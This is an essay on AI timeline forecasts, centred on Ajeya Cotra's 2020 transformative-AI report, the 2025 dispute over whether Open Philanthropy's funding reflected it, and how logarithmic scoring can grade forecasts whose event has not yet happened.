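The argument for listening to insiders is that they know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* gives this as one possible explanation for the researchers' forecasts, along with selection effects and the common tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. If human-level AI is close, the people building it should notice first, and other researchers and the public should follow as the news spreads. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that company leaders know most about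 the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

In 2020, the most important evidence that people inside AI companies had was about scaling. A team at OpenAI that included Kaplan and Amodei had found that a language model's errors fall smoothly as parameters, data and computation increase over many orders of magnitude. This suggested that a company could get better models simply by spending more. Colleagues who saw these results early had a good reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

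OpenAI published its results on how fast a model's errors fall as computation increases in January 2020, six months before Cotra finished, and she used experiments of this kind to estimate how much data a model needs. The largest uncertainty in her calculation was how low the errors must go before a model can do a scientist's job. The results didn't resolve this, so employees had to guess, as everyone else did.

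Staff at AI companies probably had a larger advantage on the growth rates that Cotra got wrong. They could see how quickly their own training methods were improving and how much money their employers hoped to raise. But if anyone at OpenAI knew in 2020 that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, the report did not reflect it, even though two OpenAI researchers advised Cotra.

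### Forecasts that have come due

Since ChatGPT, company leaders have made many more forecasts, some with dates that were plainly too early. In March 2025 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* calls this "dead wrong". The date was wrong, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

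AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts that prediction as a miss, along with Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful. Whether Altman's was a miss also depends on what "join the workforce" means, because programmers were already handing work to AI agents in 2025.

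Anthropic has said that it expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, a few months from now. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Todd found that events company leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If Amodei's forecast slipped in the same proportion, which nobody has tested for forecasts of that length, it would come true between 2027 and 2034.

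Hassabis has sounded increasingly urgent, but his forecast date has barely changed. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be a few years off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). In January 2025 he said AGI was probably three to five years away, meaning 2028 to 2030. Early in 2026 he still said three to five years, according to Kanchwala, who notes that other outlets quoted longer windows. By October his estimate was two to three years, or roughly 2028 to 2029, a change he described as "updating nearer and nearer". The middle of that window is almost exactly where it was in January 2025, so most of the apparent change is due to the passing of time.

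None of these dates is for TAI. Among insiders, Sutskever probably came closest to addressing Cotra's economic definition, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what share of GDP would come from AI by 2030. He answered that his error bars were "in log scale", and that he could imagine either a huge share or a disappointingly small one. He thought a small share was unlikely, but expected that if it happened, it would be because the models were not reliable enough. Unreliable software is not profitable to use in most jobs, so it would not count as TAI even under Cotra's conditional definition. In that case, AI could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI by 2028 while TAI was still decades away.

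## Whether the report spoke for the AI risk community

If transformative AI arrives long before 2050, Cotra's median was wrong. That counts against other people who worry about AI risk only if they shared her forecast, promoted it or based their spending on it. In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of doing all three, and some of these people then argued in public about whether they had.

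### The accusation

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, of having bad beliefs about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.) He thought these beliefs had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example on timing was Cotra's report, whose median forecast was 30 years away. On risk, he cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the danger at about 5%. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI even later.

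Apart from the two reports, Yudkowsky relied mainly on his memory of what staff had told him in person. He recalled them saying that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the foundation's view, and that his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to start from roughly that view. He therefore had a stake in the question. He called himself an outsider who had not engaged much with the foundation, and he asked insiders to correct him.

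He said that to change his mind, somebody would have to show that, before ChatGPT, people with earlier forecasts or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial amounts of money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts, or public concessions that there was a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He thought such concessions did harm, and compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of going down as early as next week.

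### What the funders believed

There is good evidence that a median around 2050 was close to the foundation's view. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a centre the foundation funded, replied on LessWrong to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation in about 2020, a median 30 years away and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right.

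Karnofsky oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He replied that his November 2021 post, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2060, was the best public account of his views then and for several years before. The person in charge of the funding therefore expected TAI about ten years later than Cotra did, which fits Yudkowsky's memory of the leadership. By December 2025, Karnofsky thought TAI was more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

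Another funder expected AGI later still. The Future Fund, a short-lived foundation financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced in September 2022 that it gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. Cotra's 2020 calculation had given a harder milestone a more than 30% chance by about 2041, and she had just moved her own median to 2040. The Future Fund is in some ways a better example for Yudkowsky's argument than the report he chose, but it also offered prizes for arguments that moved its probability below 10% or above 45%.

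The evidence that people at the foundation expected AI sooner is mostly people's memories. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the report forecast. He remembered close advisers who thought in 2017 that it was 10 to 20 years away. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research recalled that many staff had median forecasts of less than 30 years and put the risk above 10%. None of this contradicts Karnofsky's account of his own views, since staff and advisers can expect AI sooner than the person who runs the programme.

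The foundation did publish one forecast with earlier dates, Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, but it came out two months after ChatGPT and so narrowly fails Yudkowsky's test. Someone who had worked on the report's software replied that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that an almost final report was ready well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large organisation afraid of early dates could hardly have noticed the change in public mood, reversed its policy, and polished and released a long report within two months. He also mentioned an earlier report from the foundation with dates much later than Cotra's, so the foundation had published dates both earlier and later than hers.

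### How a median affects grants

Yudkowsky's claim that the median forecast determined the funding is harder to support. Shlegeris thought most of the foundation's AI safety spending went to work aimed at scenarios in which AI came sooner and posed more risk than the foundation typically forecast, because staff believed money could achieve more there.

A grant can get most of its expected value from a future that the funder considers unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder gives TAI a 15% chance by 2036, as Cotra did, and thinks a grant does ten times as much good if TAI comes that early, because few other people will have prepared. The early scenarios then contribute 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected good and the later ones 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so nearly two thirds of the grant's expected value comes from the early scenarios. Moving the median from 2050 to 2060 would barely change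 that share if the 15% stayed the same.

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, AI risk would probably still have been a focus for the foundation, but not such a high priority. The report cannot have caused the decision to prioritize AI risk so highly, because it came out four years later. He also recalled spending considerable time between 2016 and 2022 on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

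Yudkowsky did not accept this as a refutation. He thought that a funder who considers the danger distant and unlikely, but pays for some papers just in case, tends to get papers that do more harm than good. Researchers know what their funder believes, and those who disagree are less likely to apply or to succeed. Shah remembered the foundation's staff taking care to avoid this. To his frustration, one staff member he asked for an opinion refused to give it, because they did not want researchers the foundation funded to adjust their views to match.

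Yudkowsky's example of the problem was poor. He suggested that a funder could hire superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did give a low figure, 2.3%. But Schukraft states in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the foundation did not fund that tournament specifically. In December 2022, after the tournament had ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later research. One commenter pointed out that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have put the cost of the largest training run much closer to Cotra's $1 billion than to $35 million. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been worse at forecasting AI than the foundation was.

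It is also unclear what a foundation with an earlier median forecast would have funded instead. Karnofsky recalled that many people with the earliest forecasts wanted to spend more on alignment research and less on policy, and he still thought in 2025 that this would have been a mistake. Yudkowsky's sinking ship analogy suggests funding efforts to raise the alarm in public, but Shah could not remember many such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

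Karnofsky argued more broadly that a bad forecast does not prove a bad decision. A trader can make sensible purchases without a full forecast of a share's price. This is true, but it implies that the report mattered less to the foundation's work than its length and prominence suggest. In 2021 Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method, but still found it useful.

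### The prize and the reading list

The foundation's contest for challenges to its views on AI is better evidence for Yudkowsky. It opened in March 2023, after the Future Fund collapsed along with FTX, and attracted 135 entries. The six winners shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Most of the other winning essays argued that particular dangers were less likely than people feared. Yudkowsky complained that all the money had gone to arguments for later dates and lower risk.

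The judges could have been too worried about AI or not worried enough, so entries could have challenged them from either side. The foundation could reply that a contest for challenges should reward disagreement with the judges, who were more worried than most people. But if strong entries had been equally common on both sides and the judges had favoured neither, the chance of six sceptical winners would have been under 2%. Either the strong entries leaned sceptical or the judges did, and the list of winners is not enough to tell which. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

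When the contest opened, several months after ChatGPT's release, the judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so none of them thought it more likely than not. Cotra's 2020 calculation falls well inside that range.

The foundation gave a separate $75,000 to the organisers of the superforecasters' tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its own views. On the cost of training runs, at least, the tournament's forecasts proved less accurate than Cotra's.

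Open Philanthropy certainly publicised Cotra's report. Its list of key writings by staff, compiled in 2023 or later, puts the report first under AI timelines, ahead of Davidson's, although Cotra had dropped the 2050 median by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who knew the AI risk community well, saw such reports as honest attempts to open their reasoning to criticism, and he did not think the foundation was using its influence to promote their conclusions. Readers may not have noticed the difference between publishing a report and endorsing its conclusions. Shah agreed that some communities deferred to the foundation a great deal, and he attributed this mostly to its reputation for good thinking rather than its money.

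That deference may have affected careers, though career choices are harder to trace than grants. A student who expects transformative AI in 2034 rather than 2050 may want to start work at once instead of spending ten years training for research. Nobody in the 2025 dispute gave a clear example of someone whose plans the report had changed.

### Eight forecasts from 2017

Yudkowsky had singled out effective altruists in Oxford for criticism. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, replied with data from a 2017 exercise he had run with colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival. Each participant drew a curve showing the probability of AGI by each future year, without seeing anyone else's. The eight curves reached 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

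The median of these dates is 2034, and removing any one person doesn't change it. The mean is almost 2041 because two of the dates are so late. Ord, whose own date was 2034, thinks the forecasts have held up well. They are close to many forecasts made in 2026. The group's median was also 16 years earlier than the one Cotra published three years later, although the group was forecasting AGI and Cotra was forecasting TAI, which is more demanding.

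The exercise refutes the claim that Oxford researchers all expected AI to be 30 years away, but it does not show what they usually expected. MacAskill remembers 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when DeepMind's game-playing programs had alarmed people and a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI was five years away. The same eight people might have given later dates in a calmer year. Ord's colleagues also did not control Open Philanthropy's budget, so their forecasts do not meet Yudkowsky's test.

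Ord read the dates off curves he had kept, so they are more reliable than dates recalled from memory. MacAskill, writing from memory, put Ord's median at 15 years, but the recorded figure was 17. However, the curves had been private for eight years, and they came out when forecasts of the early 2030s looked good. Someone who had privately forecast 2070 would have had less reason to publish.

One commenter wished that people with confidential beliefs would publish hashes of them. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can repeat the calculation and confirm that it has not changed. If Ord had published one in 2017, nobody would need to take his word for the dates. People could still choose which of their hashed forecasts to reveal, however.

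A few public statements about AI timelines date from 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute contributed to a report for Finland's foreign ministry, which cited a survey giving human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, only 23 years ahead. This was the view of the experts surveyed, not necessarily of the institute. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in the same year that its researchers had reached no consensus, and that together they gave a medium-to-high probability to scenarios without AGI by 2035.

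### Yudkowsky's own dates

Karnofsky defended himself partly by saying that very few people had published comparably specific forecasts that now look more correct. He credited Kokotajlo but found Yudkowsky's statements vague and hard to interpret. A participant in the LessWrong discussion tried to interpret them, starting with a bet.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who considered Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, made a bet with him (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Each stands to gain or lose $100, so the odds look even, which suggests that Yudkowsky's median date for this outcome was 2030.

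The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's views than it appears, because he has had the money since 2017. In effect, he took out a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which he won't have to repay if the world ends. Someone willing to borrow on those terms could accept the bet even if they thought the world was very unlikely to end by 2030. According to the commenter who brought it up, Yudkowsky also said at the time that the bet was not very serious.

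The other main clue is a Twitter post from 2 December 2022, two days after the release of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky guessed that developers would not get to AGI just by scaling up ChatGPT, and that "it takes *surprisingly* long from here". He added that parents conceiving a child that day might have a fair chance of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in about September 2028. If "a fair chance" means roughly even odds, his median for the end of the world was late 2028 and "surprisingly long" meant about six years, but the wording reads more like a grim joke than a forecast.

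Another reader inferred a median of about 2040, or 2045 at the latest, from Yudkowsky's 2021 admission that he seemed to act as if his median were well before 2050. Readers have therefore inferred medians from 2028 to 2045 from his public statements.

The participant who brought up the bet took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's forecast and compared it with Cotra's. He moved Cotra's forecast later, to about 2056, because an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone is harder to achieve than TAI. He thought Yudkowsky's forecast would prove better if such an AI came before 2037, and Cotra's if it came later. He gave the earlier outcome a 55% chance, which put Yudkowsky only very slightly ahead.

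Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He said he had also told her that, if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. He thought it better to say "I don't know" than to say many wrong things.

Yudkowsky could legitimately criticize the method without offering a date of his own. But "your dates are too late" is already a forecast, though a vague one. It is consistent with a median of 2028 or 2045, so it gives a funder very little help in preparing for either. Yudkowsky can fairly claim credit only for the direction. He also objected to late dates much more loudly than to very early ones. When *AI 2027* came out, he disliked the title because he thought it would damage its writers' credibility when 2027 arrived, but he did not tell them so. Kokotajlo, who had worked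 on the scenario, replied that they would probably have changed the title if he had.

Yudkowsky's longer record gives little reason to trust his intuitions about dates over other people's. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology or its risks, and that he did not obviously learn from the ones that failed. It accepts that he developed many of the early arguments about AI risk, but concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

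### Choosing a representative

The candidates to represent the AI risk community give very different dates:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's group at Oxford, 2017 | AGI | 2034 |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2022 | AI ends the world | 2028 to 2030, on one reading |
| Cotra's report, 2020 | TAI | About 2050 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | TAI | 2060 |
| Future Fund, 2022 | AGI | Later than 2043 |

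If AGI arrives in 2033 and transforms the economy soon afterwards, the community, judged by the Oxford group, will have predicted the date almost perfectly sixteen years ahead. Judged by the report, it will have been about fifteen years too late, and judged by Karnofsky, about twenty-five. If AGI and TAI come in 2048 instead, the report will look excellent, and Yudkowsky and most of the Oxford group will look like alarmists. In December 2025, Matthew Barnett, who in 2022 had thought Cotra's date too early, still considered 2050 a reasonable median for TAI and put his own at around 2045.

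If transformative AI arrives at any time between now and 2065, the date will be within five years of at least one of the eight Oxford medians, Cotra's medians from 2020 and 2022, or Karnofsky's. A defender of the community could then cite the closest forecast, and a critic the furthest. People were already making similar choices in 2025. Yudkowsky chose the report, MacAskill and Ord chose Ord's forecast, and one of Cotra's defenders chose *AI 2027* as the community's best-known forecast, since its dates might turn out to be much too early.

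The forecast used to represent the community should be chosen for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. Someone who wants to know how the largest funder made decisions should look at Karnofsky's forecast, especially his probability for 2036. Someone who wants to know what ordinary members of the community believed would need a broad poll, and eight colleagues at one institute are a poor substitute. For an outsider deciding in 2020 whether to trust the community's published forecasting, the report is the right choice, because it was the most detailed forecast available and a leading funder recommended it.

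The private forecasts do not excuse a failure on that last test. If many people in the AI risk community expected AGI in the early 2030s, the community's most prominent forecast gave outside readers a later date than those members expected.

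## How to score a forecast whose event has not happened

TAI has not arrived, so nobody knows yet how many years off the report's date was. But Cotra also gave probabilities, and anyone can already calculate how they would score if TAI arrived in 2029, in 2045 or never.

### The state of the question in December 2026

The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The 20–30% a year in Cotra's definition of transformative AI would be six to ten times as fast. Even India, the fastest-growing large economy, is growing at only about 7%. AI already affects these figures, since the Fund thinks the AI boom is making up for damage from expensive oil and gas. But part of that boom is spending on chips and other equipment for AI, not work that AI does.

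Slow growth doesn't quite prove that transformative AI has yet to arrive, because Cotra's definition is conditional, and software that meets it could in principle already exist and be mostly unused. That is unlikely, because its first users would get very rich and others would copy them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

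The AI Futures Project makes the earliest of the serious forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They roughly mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself.

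Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a much later forecast. His median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). His forecast has also moved a long way, since in 2023 he put AI that could replace nearly all remote workers 40 years away. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that this will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

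Others have changed their minds this autumn too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who in 2020 predicted dates close to Cotra's, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast | Relation to TAI |
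|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Could come before TAI |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Would probably be TAI |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Would be TAI |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Harder than TAI |

None of these is a forecast of TAI. A company could replace its AI researchers while the world economy kept growing at 3%, at least for a while. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Full automation presumably includes physical jobs, which Cotra's virtual worker could not do. TAI might therefore come after the milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 and before the one Erdil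 expects in 2040, so the two sides are probably less than thirteen years apart on TAI. Some forecasters expect later dates than either side. In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 or later for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work.

### What a median leaves out

A median of 2050 is consistent with transformative AI arriving in 2031 or in 2080. The less probability the forecaster gave to the actual date, the worse the forecast scores, but the median alone doesn't show that probability.

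Alex Irpan's 2015 forecast for AGI also had a median of 2050, but it gave only a 10% chance by 2045, whereas Cotra gave TAI about 10% by 2032. If both milestones arrive in 2035, both medians will have been fifteen years too late, but only Irpan's forecast will have almost ruled out that date.

A forecast with a later median can still give a higher probability to an early date. Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today* interprets a survey of AI researchers as implying a 20% chance of TAI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. The researchers' median was ten years later than Cotra's, but she gave only a 15% chance by 2036. If TAI arrives by 2036, the researchers' forecast will have been better than hers under any scoring rule based on the probabilities given for that date.

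### The logarithmic score

The usual rule of this kind is the logarithmic score:

S = log₂ p

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0. A probability of 50% scores −1 and 25% scores −2, so each halving lowers the score by 1. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Forecasters like the rule because nobody can raise their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

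Cotra's 2020 model gave an 8% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2030. If that happens, the forecast will score log₂ 0.08 = −3.64. With the median inputs from the 2022 superforecasting tournament, the same model gave 3%, which would score −5.06. The 1.42-point difference is log₂(8/3), so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. In 2022 Cotra gave a 15% chance that TAI would arrive by 2030, which would score −2.74, or 0.91 better than her 2020 model.

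According to Hadshar, Cotra's model gives a 46% chance of transformative AI by 2050. That includes 38% for the years from 2030 to 2050 and leaves 54% for later or never. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 17% for 2030 to 2050 and 80% for later or never. Cotra's 2022 forecast gives 45% and 40% for the same periods.

| | By 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | After 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
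| Cotra's 2020 model | −3.64 | −1.40 | −0.89 |
| Same model, superforecasters' inputs | −5.06 | −2.56 | −0.32 |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | −2.74 | −1.15 | −1.32 |
| Lead of Cotra's 2020 inputs over the superforecasters' | 1.42 | 1.16 | −0.57 |
| Lead of her 2022 forecast over her 2020 model | 0.91 | 0.24 | −0.43 |

These leads are fairly small. Someone who trusted Cotra's inputs and the superforecasters' equally, and then learned that TAI had become affordable by 2030, should favour Cotra's with about 73% confidence (odds of 8 to 3). If TAI became affordable only after 2050, the same person should favour the superforecasters' inputs with about 60% confidence. The smallest leads mean almost nothing. Cotra wrote that her probabilities bounced around a lot and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day. If she had said 6% or 10% instead of 8%, the score for an event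 by 2030 would have changed by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The superforecasters' direct forecast was a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070. If TAI arrives by 2050 under both their definition and Cotra's, her model will outscore that forecast by at least 3.6 points, equivalent to odds of about 12 to 1.

The rows of the table concern different events. The 2020 model estimates when training becomes affordable, while the 2022 figures estimate when TAI arrives. If training became affordable in 2029 and TAI arrived in 2031, the first column would apply to the model and the second to the 2022 forecast. Nobody is likely to observe affordability directly, so people would have to infer it afterwards from the cost of training the system that succeeded.

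Cotra told Filan that allowing for the difference added considerable uncertainty, but less than the model already contained. She expected the calculation to overstate the chance of an early arrival, so her 2020 probability of arrival by 2030 was presumably below 8%. If so, the table understates how much better her 2022 forecast would do.

The choice of periods also affects the scores. If the event happens between 2030 and 2036, the 2022 forecast scores a full point higher, because it gave those years 20% and the 2020 model gave them about 10%. If it happens between 2036 and 2050, the 2020 model scores slightly higher, since the figures were about 29% for the 2020 model and 25% for the 2022 forecast. The table doesn't show this difference because it combines both periods into one of twenty years.

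A small part of the score can already be calculated. In 2022 Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2026. It hasn't arrived, so that forecast loses 0.15 points. Her 2020 model gave less than 5% and loses under 0.08, so the older forecast is very slightly ahead for now. Someone who had been 90% sure of TAI by now would have lost 3.3 points.

### Closeness, rivals and parts

The simplest standard is how close the median forecast comes to the date TAI actually arrives. If TAI arrives in 2028, Cotra's median will have been 22 years late, and if it arrives in 2040, 10 years late. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median was about 2090, so hers will be closer unless TAI arrives after 2070. Karnofsky would object that the method was meant to give a latest plausible date, so an early arrival would not be an error. But a latest plausible date can be wrong only if TAI comes late, so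 the method deserves little credit if TAI comes early.

A close date could also be a coincidence. Cotra's calculation assumes business as usual, but Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause. If governments enforced a long pause and TAI then arrived in 2050, she would have the right year for a reason unrelated to her model, and her forecast should be left unscored.

How well the report does depends on which forecasts it is compared with. Its median was earlier than those in the surveys of AI researchers, and later than Shane Legg's or that of OpenAI's staff. Someone in 2020 who ignored biology and guessed a 1% chance of TAI every year would have given 15% by 2036, the same as Cotra's forecast, and almost 10% by 2030, slightly more than her model. If TAI arrives by 2036, her six anchors will have scored no better than this constant guess. Her model would score better if TAI arrived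 in the following decades, since it gives 38% for 2030 to 2050 and the constant guess gives 16 or 17%. It is easy to pick 1% with hindsight, and a guess of 0.3% a year would have given only about 5% by 2036. But the comparison shows how little the report committed itself on the years that now interest people most.

The accuracy of the individual inputs is harder to score because Cotra entered her growth rates as single values. Taken literally, a single value assigns zero probability to every other value, so each input would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity. A fairer measure is the factor by which each was wrong. For 2025, her estimate of the largest run's cost was about 2.5 times too high, and her estimate of computation per dollar was about right. She forecast that algorithms would become about three times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, but at the measured rate they became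 over 200 times as efficient. Her inputs earn a decent mark if they count equally, but a failing one if they are weighted by their effect on the forecast date.

The remaining part, R, is the training requirement, which nobody can grade until TAI exists. Here, scoring the forecast by how close its date was and scoring it by the accuracy of its parts can give opposite results. At the growth rates measured since 2020, Cotra's median requirement becomes affordable in about 2031. If TAI arrives that year, her date will have been 19 years too late, but her estimate of R, which she derived from brains and horizon lengths and which was the hardest in the report, will look very accurate.

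If TAI arrives in 2050, Cotra will have been exactly right about the date because a large error in her estimate of R cancelled another large error. Even if spending growth and algorithmic progress slow sharply after 2032, developers should be able to afford 10^38 FLOP by the early 2040s. Nine more years without TAI would suggest that her median of 3 × 10^34 was more than three orders of magnitude too low, unless something other than computation was holding TAI back.

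### Whether good parts excuse a wrong date

Some critics see judging the forecast by its parts as an excuse. They argue that reaching the right conclusion is a rarer skill than producing a 169-page report full of equations, which anyone with a budget can commission. This objection is fair from a reader who planned around 2050, because that reader relied on the date and didn't need a good forecast of chip prices. Praise for the parts also means little if the person giving it chooses which parts to mention after seeing how they turned out.

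A forecast whose event has not happened can be scored by giving credit only for predictions that could have failed. That includes the prediction of a $1 billion training run by 2025, since superforecasters asked two years later predicted only $35 million, but not the general claim that the report had a good framework. Alexander's complaint in Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things", is narrower than the critics'. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but a formal test of which uncertain inputs moved the date most might have led her to revisit algorithms.

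### Whether a wrong date can still be useful

Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy's decisions depended most on whether there was a convincing case that TAI could plausibly come within 10 to 20 years, with a probability in the tens of percent. If she had found no plausible story for TAI within 30 years, she would have expected the foundation to move towards slower work, such as reaching high school students or the parents of future AI researchers, or spreading better reasoning over a generation. She did find a plausible story, though her 15% by 2036 is barely high enough to count as "tens of percent". A median of 2035 would have led to much the same decision as a median of 2050. However, the foundation was already betting on an early date before she began.

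Cotra also hoped to change the shape of other people's forecasts. She thought people tended either to expect AGI any day, because computers as powerful as a brain had become cheap, or to put it something like 70 years away, because they thought deep learning would not be enough. She showed how training could take far more computation than running a brain and still become affordable within decades, which is a reason to put probability on the years in between even if her median is wrong.

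Explicit inputs also make a forecast easier to repair. Lifland and colleagues repaired their own model this November, after METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speedup that large a probability of under 4%. They kept the model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the new figure, and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, so the new date may be wrong for the same reason. Cotra's error is better understood because other people have measured the rate she got wrong. But a repair comes too late for someone who chose a career in 2020 based on the original date.

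### One forecast and a whole group

A clear miss would be weak evidence about the judgement of everyone who worries about AI risk, even if the report represented their views. Events with an 8% probability should happen about one time in twelve. Suppose the right probability for a set of questions is 16% and a forecaster always says 8%. A rival who says 16% would score only 0.05 points more per question on average, so it would take nearly ninety separate questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the rival is better.

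TAI can arrive only once, and the people forecasting it read each other's work, so a hundred forecasts of its arrival provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests. The growth rates and benchmark scores are more useful here because there are more of them and they can be checked sooner. They aren't fully independent either, because they share causes such as faster progress in algorithms.

### Calling it a miss now

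People who already call the 2050 forecast wrong are comparing it with other forecasts, which can also be wrong. Forecasts of earlier dates have changed a great deal. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions*, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is 2029 and Lifland's is in the early 2030s. Both now expect a superhuman AI researcher, probably a harder milestone, in 2027. The largest reason for the latest change was a single report about one company. It would be rash to treat the new dates as correct. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027, or if it assumes they won't.

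A reader can grade a forecast provisionally, without choosing a date for the event, by averaging the scores over the dates that still seem possible. For example, a hypothetical reader might give TAI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, 45% between 2030 and 2050, and 15% later or never, and ignore the gap between when TAI becomes affordable and when it arrives. That reader should expect Cotra's 2020 inputs to beat the superforecasters' by about 1.0 point, and her 2022 forecast to beat her 2020 model by about 0.4.

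A sceptic might give 5%, 40% and 55%, which is close to the expert panel's view. The sceptic should still expect Cotra's 2020 inputs to score about 0.2 points better than the superforecasters'. Only someone who thinks there is roughly a two-thirds chance or more that TAI will not arrive until after 2050 should expect hers to score worse. However, the sceptic should expect her 2022 forecast to score about 0.1 points worse than the 2020 model, so whether she improved her forecast by moving the median to 2040 still depends on whose view of the next 25 years one accepts.
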